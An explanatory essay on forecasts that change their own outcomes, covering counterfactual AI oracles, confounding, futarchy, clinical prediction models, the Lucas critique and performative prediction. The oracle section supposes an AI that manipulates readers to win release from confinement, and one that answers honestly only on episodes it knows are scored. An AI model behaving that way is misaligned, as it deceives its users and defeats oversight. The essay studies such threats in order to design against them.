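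Policy makers usually want to know how much a decision would change the outcome, and measurement wouldn't settle that. For example, officials deciding whether to recommend a booster need to compare the outcomes with and without the recommendation, but once they recommend it, no one can observe the outcome without it. Howerton and colleagues note that such contrasts may matter most for a decision, and that their evaluation doesn't assess them.

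## Forecasts conditional on nobody acting on them

A forecaster can also give the probability of an outcome if nobody reads the forecast, which is 0.8 for the bridge and 0.05 for the bank. An unread forecast can't change the outcome, so each question has one correct answer, and neither the nonexistence problem nor the selection problem arises. But people ask for forecasts in order to read them, and a forecaster whose every forecast reaches the public never observes what happens when nobody reads one.

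### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a way around this called the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. They worry that it could get more reward by manipulating its readers than by informing them. They therefore assume, as a worst case, that some possible answer would persuade people to release the system from confinement, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

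The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator asks for the value of something measurable, F, and the system gives an answer, o.
2. A random device then erases the answer with a small probability, ε.
3. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does anyone read the answer.
4. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic process waits for the true value of F and pays the system by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome expects most by reporting its true belief.

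Suppose the payment is −(F − o)², so that larger errors cost more. Let M and V be the mean and variance of F on erased occasions. Then

expected reward = −ε × (V + (M − o)²).

Nobody reads o on those occasions, so neither M nor V depends on it, and the best answer is o = M. At the bridge, where F is 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise, M is 0.8. Manipulating readers can't increase the reward, which is already zero by the time they see the answer. A smaller ε lowers the expected reward but doesn't change the best answer.

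*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy.

In machine learning, erasing an answer amounts to selecting that episode for training, as the title of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* stresses that the selection happens after the system has answered. A system that knew beforehand which answers would be used for training could answer accurately in those cases and manipulatively in the rest.

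With one answer in 100 erased, it takes 100 occasions on average to get one scored result. It can easily take longer. There is a 37% chance of no erasure in the first 100 occasions, and it takes 299 occasions to have a 95% chance of at least one. A daily traffic service would get three or four scored mornings a year and need about 27 years to collect 100. Erasing one answer in ten would cut this to under three years, but drivers would go without a forecast on about 36 mornings a year.

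*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that erases answers only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. The answers then depend on how well that model represents an unread forecast, and there are no real erasures to check the model against.

### Other forecasts on the same question

Erasing an oracle's answer doesn't help if people get another answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after erasing the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what happens after people read the second one's answer.

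That rule may be hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want every answer and to rephrase their questions and ask again. They also describe two AI companies, each consulting its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but predicts the effects of the other's forecast, and the only stable pairs of answers are fixed points.

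Two newspapers forecasting the failure of the same bank would face the selection problem again, even if each followed the procedure correctly. Suppose each hides its forecast on a randomly chosen 1 in 100 days, independently of the other, and learns only from those days. If both usually publish about 0.89, then on a day when one hides its forecast, depositors nearly always read the other's and run. The bank fails with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.89, so both papers look accurate. They would look equally accurate if both published 0.05. A shared random device that hid both forecasts on the same days would make 0.05 the only accurate forecast again, but the rivals would have to agree to use it.

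### Four designs on one toy problem

Armstrong later compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs. On each turn, an oracle announces a number x from −5 to 5, which affects the average of a random outcome y. The oracle's loss is (x − y)².

The problem has two fixed points, −2 and 4. Outcomes vary more after some announcements than others, so announcing −2 has an average loss of 1 and announcing 4 has an average loss of 16, even though both are correct. Announcing −2.5 leads to exactly −3, which makes it slightly wrong but gives a loss of only 0.25. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent cheating by hacking the system or tricking its operators.

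| Design | How it chooses x | Where it ends up | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | averages all past outcomes, as if x had no effect | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low bandwidth | tries the 11 whole numbers and keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High bandwidth | tries 101 values, 0.1 apart, and keeps the best | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | averages past outcomes from erased turns only | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if read |

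The percentages come from 1,000 runs of 10,000 turns each. In the counterfactual design, one turn in ten is an erasure, which replaces the oracle's answer with 0. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so the oracle learns to answer 1. Armstrong reports that its loss falls to zero, but he measures only the distance from the average outcome. The other losses include random variation, and if this one did too, it would be 1 on erased turns. When people read the answer 1, his formula gives an average outcome of 2 and a loss of 2.

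The counterfactual oracle is therefore less accurate on read turns than the low-bandwidth one. But it gains nothing by cheating, whereas the low-bandwidth oracle avoids cheating only because 2.5 isn't a whole number.

The deluded and counterfactual designs apply the same averaging rule to different data. The deluded oracle learns from outcomes that its own announcements have shifted, and in most runs it drifts to the fixed point with the larger loss. Its forecast there is self-fulfilling, even though the oracle does not model its own influence.

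### Predictors that do not model themselves

Some proposals nevertheless try to make a predictor safe by building it without self-awareness. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to fill in missing parts of a large dataset, such as the internet, but has no concept of "me". It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico runs a new AI project without concluding that it is that project. The post argues that such a system would not manipulate anyone because it would be unaware that its answers affect the world.

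But a predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast by modelling another reliable predictor. Suppose the system knows of a newspaper whose forecasts are nearly always accurate, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail. It constructs a story of the coming weeks and revises whatever looks implausible. A story in which the newspaper publishes a 0.3 chance of failure and depositors stay looks wrong, because the true chance would then be 0.05 and the newspaper is rarely that far off. The system can make the story consistent by changing the published figure to 0.05, or by changing it to 0.9 and adding a bank run.

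The system may settle on either story. If it reports the bank run and depositors believe the report, the run happens. The trusted forecaster in the story could even be the system itself, whose only information about itself comes from press reports.

A predictor that is unaware of itself can still have this problem, though this doesn't show that every such predictor would. One that worked forward from causes, without revising the newspaper's forecast to fit what followed, might not. In the bridge example, no revision of the forecast would produce a consistent story.

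*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a related problem. After the system has helped to cure cancer, someone might ask it how Alzheimer's will be cured, and it might answer that scientists in Mexico will learn the cure from their own oracle. The paper suggests asking instead for a cure found by people with no access to any AI oracle. Rubi and Johannes note that nobody knows how to train a system to predict a world where oracles can't exist, because there are no real cases from that world to score its answers against. Hiding the system's answer at random would still leave other predictors in place.

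A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. A system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training it for accuracy may produce a self-model.

### When people read the answer after all

Suppose the traffic service uses a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle with an erasure probability of 1 in 100. Over 1,000 mornings, it hides about ten forecasts, and jams occur on about eight of those mornings, matching the forecast of 0.8. On the other 990 mornings, drivers read the forecast and divert, which lowers the chance of a jam to 0.2. Jams occur on about 198 of those mornings, but a reader who took 0.8 as the actual chance of a jam would expect 792.

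The average squared error on read mornings is 0.52. Announcing 0.5 every day would lower it to 0.25, although that forecast would also be wrong. The oracle's own score doesn't include these errors because it covers only the ten hidden mornings.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world" once someone has read it. The reader knows the answer's premise is false. A reaction-conditional forecast can at least include an entry for the reaction that occurs.

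Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the same limit with a small neural network, trained only on erased answers to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a prediction of 6, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones.

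The baseline's error depends on how much announcing it changes the outcome. The bank's 0.05 is still correct after the newspaper publishes it, but the bridge's 0.8 is off by 0.6 once announced. The baseline alone doesn't show how large the error will be, because the bridge's would also be 0.8 if drivers ignored the traffic service.

A forecast that assumes nobody will act on it is more useful when the reader wants to know what to prevent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. The 0.8 assumes that nobody intervenes, so a transport official can use it to see that the bridge needs attention. If the official acts and the road is then clear, that doesn't show that the warning was mistaken.

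### Budget projections under current law

Governments publish baselines of this kind every year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the budget for the US Congress, projects the federal budget over ten years, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. CBO (2026) projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion in 2026 and $3.1 trillion in 2036, with federal debt rising from 101% to 120% of GDP. If Congress responds by raising taxes, the deficit will be smaller than projected, but that won't make the projection wrong about what would have happened under the old laws.

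The baseline also gives lawmakers a consistent standard for comparing proposals. CBO estimates that a major tax and spending law of 2025 added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over 2026–2035. If CBO had built a guess that the law would pass into its baseline, the baseline would already have included part of that sum, and the law would have looked cheaper. When CBO analysed the President's 2026 budget proposals, it first updated its spending projections for laws enacted since February, so it could measure the proposals against the law at the time.

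These projections rule out only one reaction, a change in the law. They still allow others to react, and CBO's latest outlook projects that the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates during 2026. So they are closer to one entry in a reaction-conditional forecast than to a forecast of what would happen if nobody read them. If investors read an alarming debt projection and demand higher interest, the government's borrowing costs could rise without any new law.

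A forecast that assumes no change in the law still needs rules for what counts as no change. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, explains its rules in *Current Services Estimates* for fiscal 2027. Congress funds many programmes one year at a time, so under a strict reading of current law they would shut down when their money ran out. In OMB's baseline, their funding instead continues and rises with inflation. The baseline also extends certain taxes past their legal expiry dates, including some that pay for highways and airports.

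OMB's baseline leaves policy unchanged, but its economic assumptions are based on the President's proposals passing. OMB concedes that separate assumptions for the baseline would be economically reasonable, but argues that they would complicate the budget and make the effects of policy harder to isolate. Using the same assumptions makes comparison easier but gives a less faithful picture of unchanged policy. OMB's figures imply a deficit of about $1.7 trillion in 2036, far below CBO's $3.1 trillion. The two agencies also used different cut-off dates and rules, so this convention can't explain the whole gap.

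## What the predictor must know about causes

Past records can show accurately how often harm follows an evacuation and still mislead a town that is deciding whether to evacuate. Suppose that half of all storms are severe, and that towns evacuate in 80% of severe storms and 20% of mild ones. A severe storm causes serious harm with probability 0.6 if the town stays and 0.3 if it evacuates. For a mild storm, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. Evacuating therefore halves the risk in any storm. On average, 1,000 storms would leave these records:

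| | Storms | Storms with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, town evacuates | 400 | 120 |
| Severe, town stays | 100 | 60 |
| Mild, town evacuates | 100 | 5 |
| Mild, town stays | 400 | 40 |

Towns evacuated in 500 storms, and harm followed in 125 of them (25%). They stayed in the other 500, and harm followed in 100 (20%). A forecaster who copied these figures into a reaction-conditional forecast would make evacuation look dangerous.

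If every town evacuated, harm would follow 30% of the 500 severe storms and 5% of the 500 mild ones, for a total of 150 + 25 = 175 storms, or 17.5%. If no town ever evacuated, the total would be 300 + 50 = 350, or 35%.

The records mislead because 80% of evacuations took place in severe storms, while only 20% of the storms in which towns stayed were severe. Statisticians call this *confounding*: severity affects both the reaction and the outcome. Write A for the reaction, Y for serious harm and Z for severity, and let do(A = a) mean that someone imposes the reaction a whatever the storm. Then

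P(Y | A = a) = Σ P(Y | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z | A = a)

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z),

where both sums run over the values of Z. The lower line is the *adjustment formula*. The two lines differ only in their weights. For evacuations, the upper one weights severe and mild storms 80 to 20, as the records do, and the lower one weights them 50 to 50, as the weather does.

Both figures are useful. An insurer who knows only that a town evacuated should put the chance of harm at 25%. A mayor who must set an evacuation rule before the season starts needs the chances of harm with and without evacuation, which are 17.5% and 35%. If she can wait until she knows a storm is severe, she can compare 30% with 60% instead.

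The formula works only if the records include every common cause of the reaction and the outcome. If towns with weak sea walls evacuate more readily, and the records omit the state of the walls, adjusting for severity will leave some of the error. The records must also include both towns that evacuated and towns that stayed in each kind of storm. If towns had evacuated in every severe storm, there would be no cases from which to estimate the 0.6.

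Confounding also makes the correct entries depend on the forecast again, which removes the main benefit of conditioning on the reaction. Suppose towns read that harm follows 25% of evacuations and 20% of decisions to stay, and because of this they now evacuate in only half of severe storms and no mild ones. Harm then follows 30% of evacuations and about 27% of decisions to stay. Both published entries are now wrong, evacuation still looks like the worse choice, and overall harm has risen from 22.5% of storms to 27.5%. The causal figures are still 17.5% for evacuating and 35% for staying.

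Here two arrows meet head to head at the decision to evacuate, since the forecast and the storm both influence it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* excludes this case by assuming that nothing hidden affects both reaction and outcome, which makes the conditional and causal probabilities equal. If a forecaster can measure the storm's severity, adding it to the condition also restores d-separation, but the forecaster must then report four entries instead of two.

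### Conditional prediction markets

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. A conditional market refunds every trade unless a given condition is met. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a storm does serious harm, with refunds unless the town evacuates. If people trade before the storm arrives and the town decides after seeing it, the fair price is 25 cents, and the matching contract for staying is worth 20 cents. Anyone who sold the evacuation contract at its causal value of 17.5 cents would lose 7.5 cents on average each time a town evacuated. Sensible traders therefore ignore the causal value, and a town that relied on the prices to decide would stay.

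The economist Robin Hanson has proposed governing by such markets. Under his system, futarchy, an organisation adopts whichever policy has the better conditional price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the problem of confounding in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has pressed it since in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. In one of Dynomight's examples, a company's chief executive is slightly worse than his likely replacement, and the board chair may secretly want to ruin him. If she dismisses him, traders will suspect that she also wants to harm the company. The share price conditional on dismissal can therefore be low even though the dismissal itself would help.

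The problem remains even if prices determine the decision, so that no official can act on private knowledge. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. The operator flips the coin whose contract is more expensive, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds trades on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B is worth more to someone who expects other traders to find out which way it lands. If they learn that it lands heads, the contract's price rises, the coin is flipped and the buyer gets $1, whereas if they learn that it lands tails, the price collapses and the buyer gets a refund.

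In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a real market that Bolton Bailey ran on these coins. Traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's until Bailey revealed coin B's nature a day before the close. Hanson accepts the result but says that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. In Bailey's market, the prices were right by the close. Hanson would let insiders trade and would announce the moment of decision, so that the last prices reflect whatever the decision maker knows. In the storm example, traders would see the same weather reports as the town and trade until it decides. The contracts for a severe storm would then cost 30 cents for evacuating and 60 cents for staying, which are the right prices to compare.

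Dynomight describes a version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that coin B's nature is revealed. The two events are equally likely to come first, so the operator flips coin B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. The probability that the operator flips coin B and it lands heads is 0.59, so a fair price is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. Someone who followed the price would pick a coin only one percentage point worse than the best, but would overestimate its chances by 15 points. To address this, Hanson proposes holding a new market before each possible decision date, with waiting as one of the options.

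*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that better timing won't be enough, because traders' own beliefs can act as the hidden cause. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. Everyone knows the bull is a waste of money, but each trader has only a hazy private view of the economy. If they all expect such a proposal to pass only in good times, its approval would be good news about the economy, so the contract conditional on approval is worth more and the bull gets built. Hanson's remedy works here only if the final prices already reflect everything traders know, since they then learn nothing new from approval. The two sides agree that later information biases prices, and disagree mainly about how fully prices can reflect it beforehand. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson calls the problem rare, but he supports this with worked examples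 rather than a count of real decisions.

Random decisions remove the bias if the contracts pay out only on them. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, on a double one, letting a coin toss settle the policy. In the storm example, contracts that paid out only on those occasions would trade at the causal values of 17.5 and 35 cents. Randomising a few decisions but paying out on all of them removes much less of the bias. If a coin toss replaced the town's choice in 5% of storms, the prices would move only from 25 and 20 cents to 24.6 and 20.8.

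Bets that rarely pay out are cheap to manipulate, however. In an example from the bronze bull essay, a coin toss awards 1% of government contracts, and the bets settle only on those. For the other 99%, officials choose the company with the higher price 80% of the time. A company that bids up its own price then wins the work through the officials about 79% of the time and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it could lose 158 times the value of the work on those occasions and still break even. The essay concludes that no payout rule can both reveal causal effects and let anyone act on them. That seems too strong, since a trader with no interest in who wins the work still does best by estimating the causal effect. But someone has to keep interested parties out or give other traders enough reason to bet against them.

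### Accurate clinical models that do harm

Hospitals face a similar problem when they use risk predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has given palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to use a model and treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats patients who benefit little and withholds treatment from those it could have helped.

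Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. With fast-growing ones, 50% survive with it and 30% without. In the old records, the survival rates are 70% for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones, and the model predicts these rates. Once the centre acts on the predictions, survival with fast-growing tumours falls to 30%, and overall survival falls from 60% to 50%.

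A common check on such models is the AUC, which measures how well they rank patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the change, because the gap between the groups widened. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would conclude the model had improved.

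Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model splits patients into two groups. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital now reserves it for patients with good prospects, the AUC can't fall (leaving aside groups in which everyone or no one survives). In simulations without extreme treatment effects, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1. A helpful model's AUC can also fall. If a hospital starts giving an effective drug to patients the model identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, their risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC drops. Withdrawing the model because of that drop would harm patients.

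Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would reveal a change at the cancer centre, since the model predicts 0.5 for patients of whom only 30% now survive. But the check would also flag changes that help patients, because in the paper's setting a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after the policy changes only if treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed. Retraining on the centre's new records would remove the miscalibration, since the model would then predict 0.3 for fast-growing tumours, but those patients would still go without a treatment that helps them.

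*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would have received ECMO.

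*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis. This would reduce the feedback, but doctors may have continued treating those patients because they looked stronger than their records suggested. That unrecorded strength would then confound the estimate and make treatment look more effective than it is.

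Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict each patient's outcome under each treatment. These predictions are reaction-conditional forecasts in which the reaction is the hospital's choice of treatment. Building such a model requires large randomised trials, or records of everything that influences both treatment and survival. They would test whether using a model helps by giving randomly chosen caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

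### When a new policy changes the effects themselves

Even an effect that a forecaster has estimated correctly can change when the policy does. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this argument in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. He wrote such a model as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes government policy, ε is random disturbance and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. But θ reflects how people decide what to buy, invest and charge, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect from policy. When a new policy changes their expectations, it also changes θ.

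Lucas's simplest example is consumer spending. Suppose people spend according to their expected long-run income, which they judge from their income so far. In his formula, which he builds from earlier work by Milton Friedman and John Muth, an extra dollar of income today raises spending by k(1 − βλ) dollars. Here k is the share of long-run income that people spend, β is the weight they give to next year's income relative to this year's, and λ is close to 1 if past changes in income were mostly temporary and close to 0 if they mostly lasted. With k = 0.9 and β = 0.95, people spend about 22 cents of the extra dollar if λ is 0.8, and about 73 cents if it is 0.2. A government that measured the smaller response during years of one-off rebates would badly underestimate how much lasting tax cuts would raise spending, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

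Lucas accepted that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors, which let them follow θ as it drifted. He argued that this success gave no support to the same models' simulations of new policies. Likewise, a traffic service with a record of excellent daily forecasts could be quite wrong about what would happen if it changed how it forecasts.

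The storm figures are open to the same objection. If every storm brought an evacuation order, residents might stop taking the orders seriously. Suppose the orders then reduced the risk by only half as much, to 0.45 in severe storms and 0.075 in mild ones. Harm would follow about 26% of storms instead of 17.5%. Adjusting for severity can't correct this, because no past storm occurred under the new policy.

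*Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* offered an early remedy, which was to simulate a new policy in an existing model while letting people's expectations adjust as if they understood that policy. The forecaster then needs a theory of expectations as well as data, and the result can be no more reliable than that theory. Grossman also notes, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, that the approach of Lucas and Thomas Sargent is vulnerable to the same critique. Governments choose their policies for reasons, and people who understand those reasons may anticipate a change and act before it happens. Grossman therefore separates a counterfactual, which estimates what a different policy would do, from a forecast, which must also predict the policy.

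### Announcements the predictor would never make

A predictor that always announces its best estimate will announce the same number whenever it has the same evidence, so every other announcement has probability zero given that evidence. The ordinary conditional probability of an outcome given one of those other announcements is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But an outcome map must include an entry for each of them.

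Filling the gap by asking what would have led the predictor to announce something else can give the wrong answer. Suppose a newspaper that nobody reads publishes 0.05 for sound banks and 0.9 for insolvent ones, and those are the true chances of failure. Today its evidence shows that the bank is sound. If it published 0.9 anyway, the correct entry would still be 0.05, because a number that nobody reads can't affect the bank. Someone who reasoned that the newspaper publishes 0.9 only about insolvent banks would wrongly enter 0.9.

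The usual answer is to define the entry by an intervention on the output, in which somebody changes the number before it is printed and leaves the bank and the evidence as they are. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij treat reactions that can't occur in the same way. This definition gives every entry a meaning but provides no data for estimating it.

It also leaves part of the imagined event unspecified. Readers of an ordinary newspaper don't know that somebody has overwritten the number. If the newspaper has never published anything above 0.3, a sudden 0.9 will make them wonder what its reporters have discovered, or whether the figure is a misprint. The entry must account for these inferences because the announcement causes them. The forecaster must also specify which published numbers the intervention changes. If the printed number changes but the newspaper's website still gives 0.05, depositors will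 react differently than if both change.

Varying the announcement at random makes the imagined event real. A randomly chosen announcement doesn't depend on the weather or anything else that affects traffic, so its effect isn't confounded. But this method is slow. If a random device sets the announcement on 1 morning in 100 and picks evenly among the 101 whole percentages, each number comes up on average once in 10,100 mornings, or about 28 years. Estimating the map from many deployments at once would take less time.

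Readers may also guess which announcements came from the device. Suppose drivers know that the service's honest forecast is always 0.6. They can then tell that a forecast of 0.1 is random, so they learn nothing from it and behave as if they had heard no forecast. The experiment measures the effect of an obviously random number, but the entry was supposed to describe a forecast that drivers took seriously. If the service honestly announces 0.1 on 5% of mornings, only about 1 in 500 forecasts of 0.1 comes from the device, so drivers have little reason to doubt them. Randomisation therefore works best for numbers that are wrong today but common on other days. It helps little with a number the service would never honestly announce, unless drivers don't know that.

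### Whether people would believe the announcement

An announcement that people dismiss won't have the same effects as one they trust. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes credibility among four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself: people must find it credible enough to use, they must use it, their use must be able to affect the outcome, and the predicted outcome must occur.

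Let c be the probability that people believe an announcement a. The entry for a is then

f(a) = c × (outcome if they believe it) + (1 − c) × (outcome if they ignore it).

In the bank example, suppose depositors either all believe the newspaper or all ignore it. If they are certain to believe a forecast of 0.9, the bank fails with probability 0.9 and the forecast is correct. If the probability c that they believe it is one half, the entry for 0.9 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, so a forecast of 0.9 is no longer correct. A forecast of 0.475 isn't correct either, because it is below the level at which depositors run, and the bank would fail with probability only 0.05. The only fixed point is now 0.05, so there is no longer a selection problem.

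The forecaster can avoid estimating c by reporting what would follow if people believed the announcement. This works like a reaction-conditional forecast, with belief as part of the condition. It is useful for showing how much harm a trusted false alarm could do. But the entry doesn't give the chance of failure after publication, because the editor who prints it can't choose whether depositors believe it.

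The forecaster also can't estimate c once and use it for the whole map, because people may accept a familiar forecast and reject a startling one. Their trust also depends on how the newspaper has chosen its forecasts before, so Lucas's objection applies to c too. If a newspaper began printing 0.9 for sound banks, it would lose credibility as the banks survived, and every entry in its map would change. Researchers could measure belief in the forecasts it does print by surveying people before and after publication. For forecasts it would never print, they can only ask people how they think they would react, and people may predict their own reactions poorly.

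## Learning the map from data

A forecaster can learn how people react to announcements by publishing different ones and recording what happens after each one. Most research on how to do this efficiently belongs to performative prediction, a field that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded with the paper *Performative Prediction*.

Their forecaster deploys a model instead of announcing one number. For instance, a lender's model might predict each applicant's chance of default from their income and debts. Once the lender starts using the model, some applicants close credit cards to improve their scores, and some borrowers default because they are charged high interest. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each debt. The *distribution map* D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of applicants' characteristics and outcomes that results from deploying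 that model.

A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows the distribution D(θ).

Here z is one person's record, and ℓ measures how badly the model predicts it, for example by squared error. Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the data used to test them.

A model is *performatively stable* if it predicts the data resulting from its own use at least as well as any other model would. Refitting it to that data would therefore give the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which measures a model's error on the data that its own use would produce.

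Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with biased coins. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ, so that bolder forecasts make the coin more biased. The stable choice is θ = 0.25, because the forecaster announces 0.75 and the true probability is 0.75. The optimal choice is θ = 1/3, which means announcing 0.83 when the true probability will be 0.77. This forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is 0.183 instead of 0.188, because exaggerating makes the coin easier to predict. (Reducing error by moving the outcome is a form of steering, which a later section discusses.)

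An optimal model can also exist when there is no stable one. The bridge has no stable forecast, but announcing 0.5 gives the lowest possible average squared error.

### Retraining without learning the map

Organisations usually deal with changing data by refitting their models to the latest records. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version repeated risk minimisation. If θₜ is the current model, the next one is

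θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

Suppose a newspaper forecasts attendance at a night market, in hundreds of people. People like a crowd, so a higher forecast attracts more of them. A forecast of 0 brings an average attendance of 10, and a forecast of 10 brings 14. Suppose also that the outcome map is a straight line, so average attendance is 10 + 0.4a when the forecast is a. If the newspaper starts at 0 and then always announces the latest average, it will publish 0, 10, 14, 15.6, 16.24 and so on. The forecasts approach about 16.7, where the forecast equals the average attendance.

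The newspaper only needs to know the average attendance that followed its latest announcement. It doesn't need to know the slope of the line, or even that its forecasts affect attendance. Retraining works here because the slope is less than one, so each round leaves 0.4 of the remaining distance to the fixed point.

The general theorem has the same form. The sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining reduces the distance to it to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. For a single number scored by squared error, γ equals β, so the map's slope must stay between −1 and 1.

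The smoothed bridge fails this condition because its slope is −3. A service that starts at 0.52, close to the correct forecast of 0.5, will next announce 0.44, then 0.68, and after that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. A service that drew a line through its first two results would find a slope of −3 and a fixed point at exactly 0.5. (It would need hundreds of mornings at each announcement to estimate those probabilities well.)

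Retraining can also settle on a very bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable choice is the worst one available. The example is purely algebraic, but it could describe a shop choosing an amount of advertising θ between 0 and 1. The shop earns z for each unit of advertising and pays θ²/2 in total, so its profit is θz − θ²/2. The shop doesn't know that more advertising makes every unit more effective, with z = 0.75θ.

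Full advertising would earn the shop 0.25. But if the shop treats the latest z as fixed, its best choice at each step is to set θ equal to that z. Starting from θ = 1, it cuts its advertising to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to zero, where it earns nothing.

A forecaster needs only the data produced under a model to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under the alternatives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since a forecaster who looks only at the data it produces will never find a reason to replace it, even if a much better model exists.

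A model can be stable even if its predictions leave out its own influence. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a model that predicts what would happen without its deployment. In the paper's setting, a forecaster can correct the data collected after deployment to recover this baseline, so retraining on the corrected data keeps returning the same model. But the model doesn't minimise performative risk, for the same reason that the bridge's 0.8 is a poor forecast once drivers have read it.

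### Fitting a map and then using it

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse a more direct approach with three steps:

1. Deploy a varied set of models, chosen at random, and record the data that follow each one.
2. Choose a family of possible maps that differ only in a few numbers, b, and find the b that best fits the records.
3. Treat the fitted map as if it were true, and calculate which model would have the lowest performative risk.

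The last step takes only computing time, because the fitted map can simulate the results of models that nobody has deployed. The family in step 2 contains the forecaster's assumptions about how people react. One family in the paper assumes that a fraction b of outcomes turn out exactly as predicted, while the rest follow the pattern from before the model existed. With this family, the forecaster only has to estimate b from the data.

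For the night market, suppose the newspaper has tried announcing 0 and 10 and assumes that attendance depends linearly on the announced number a. It fits 10 + 0.4a, then solves a = 10 + 0.4a to get a stable forecast of about 16.7. If attendance is equally variable after every announcement, this forecast is also optimal.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the model chosen in step 3 satisfies

PR(chosen model) − PR(best model) ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

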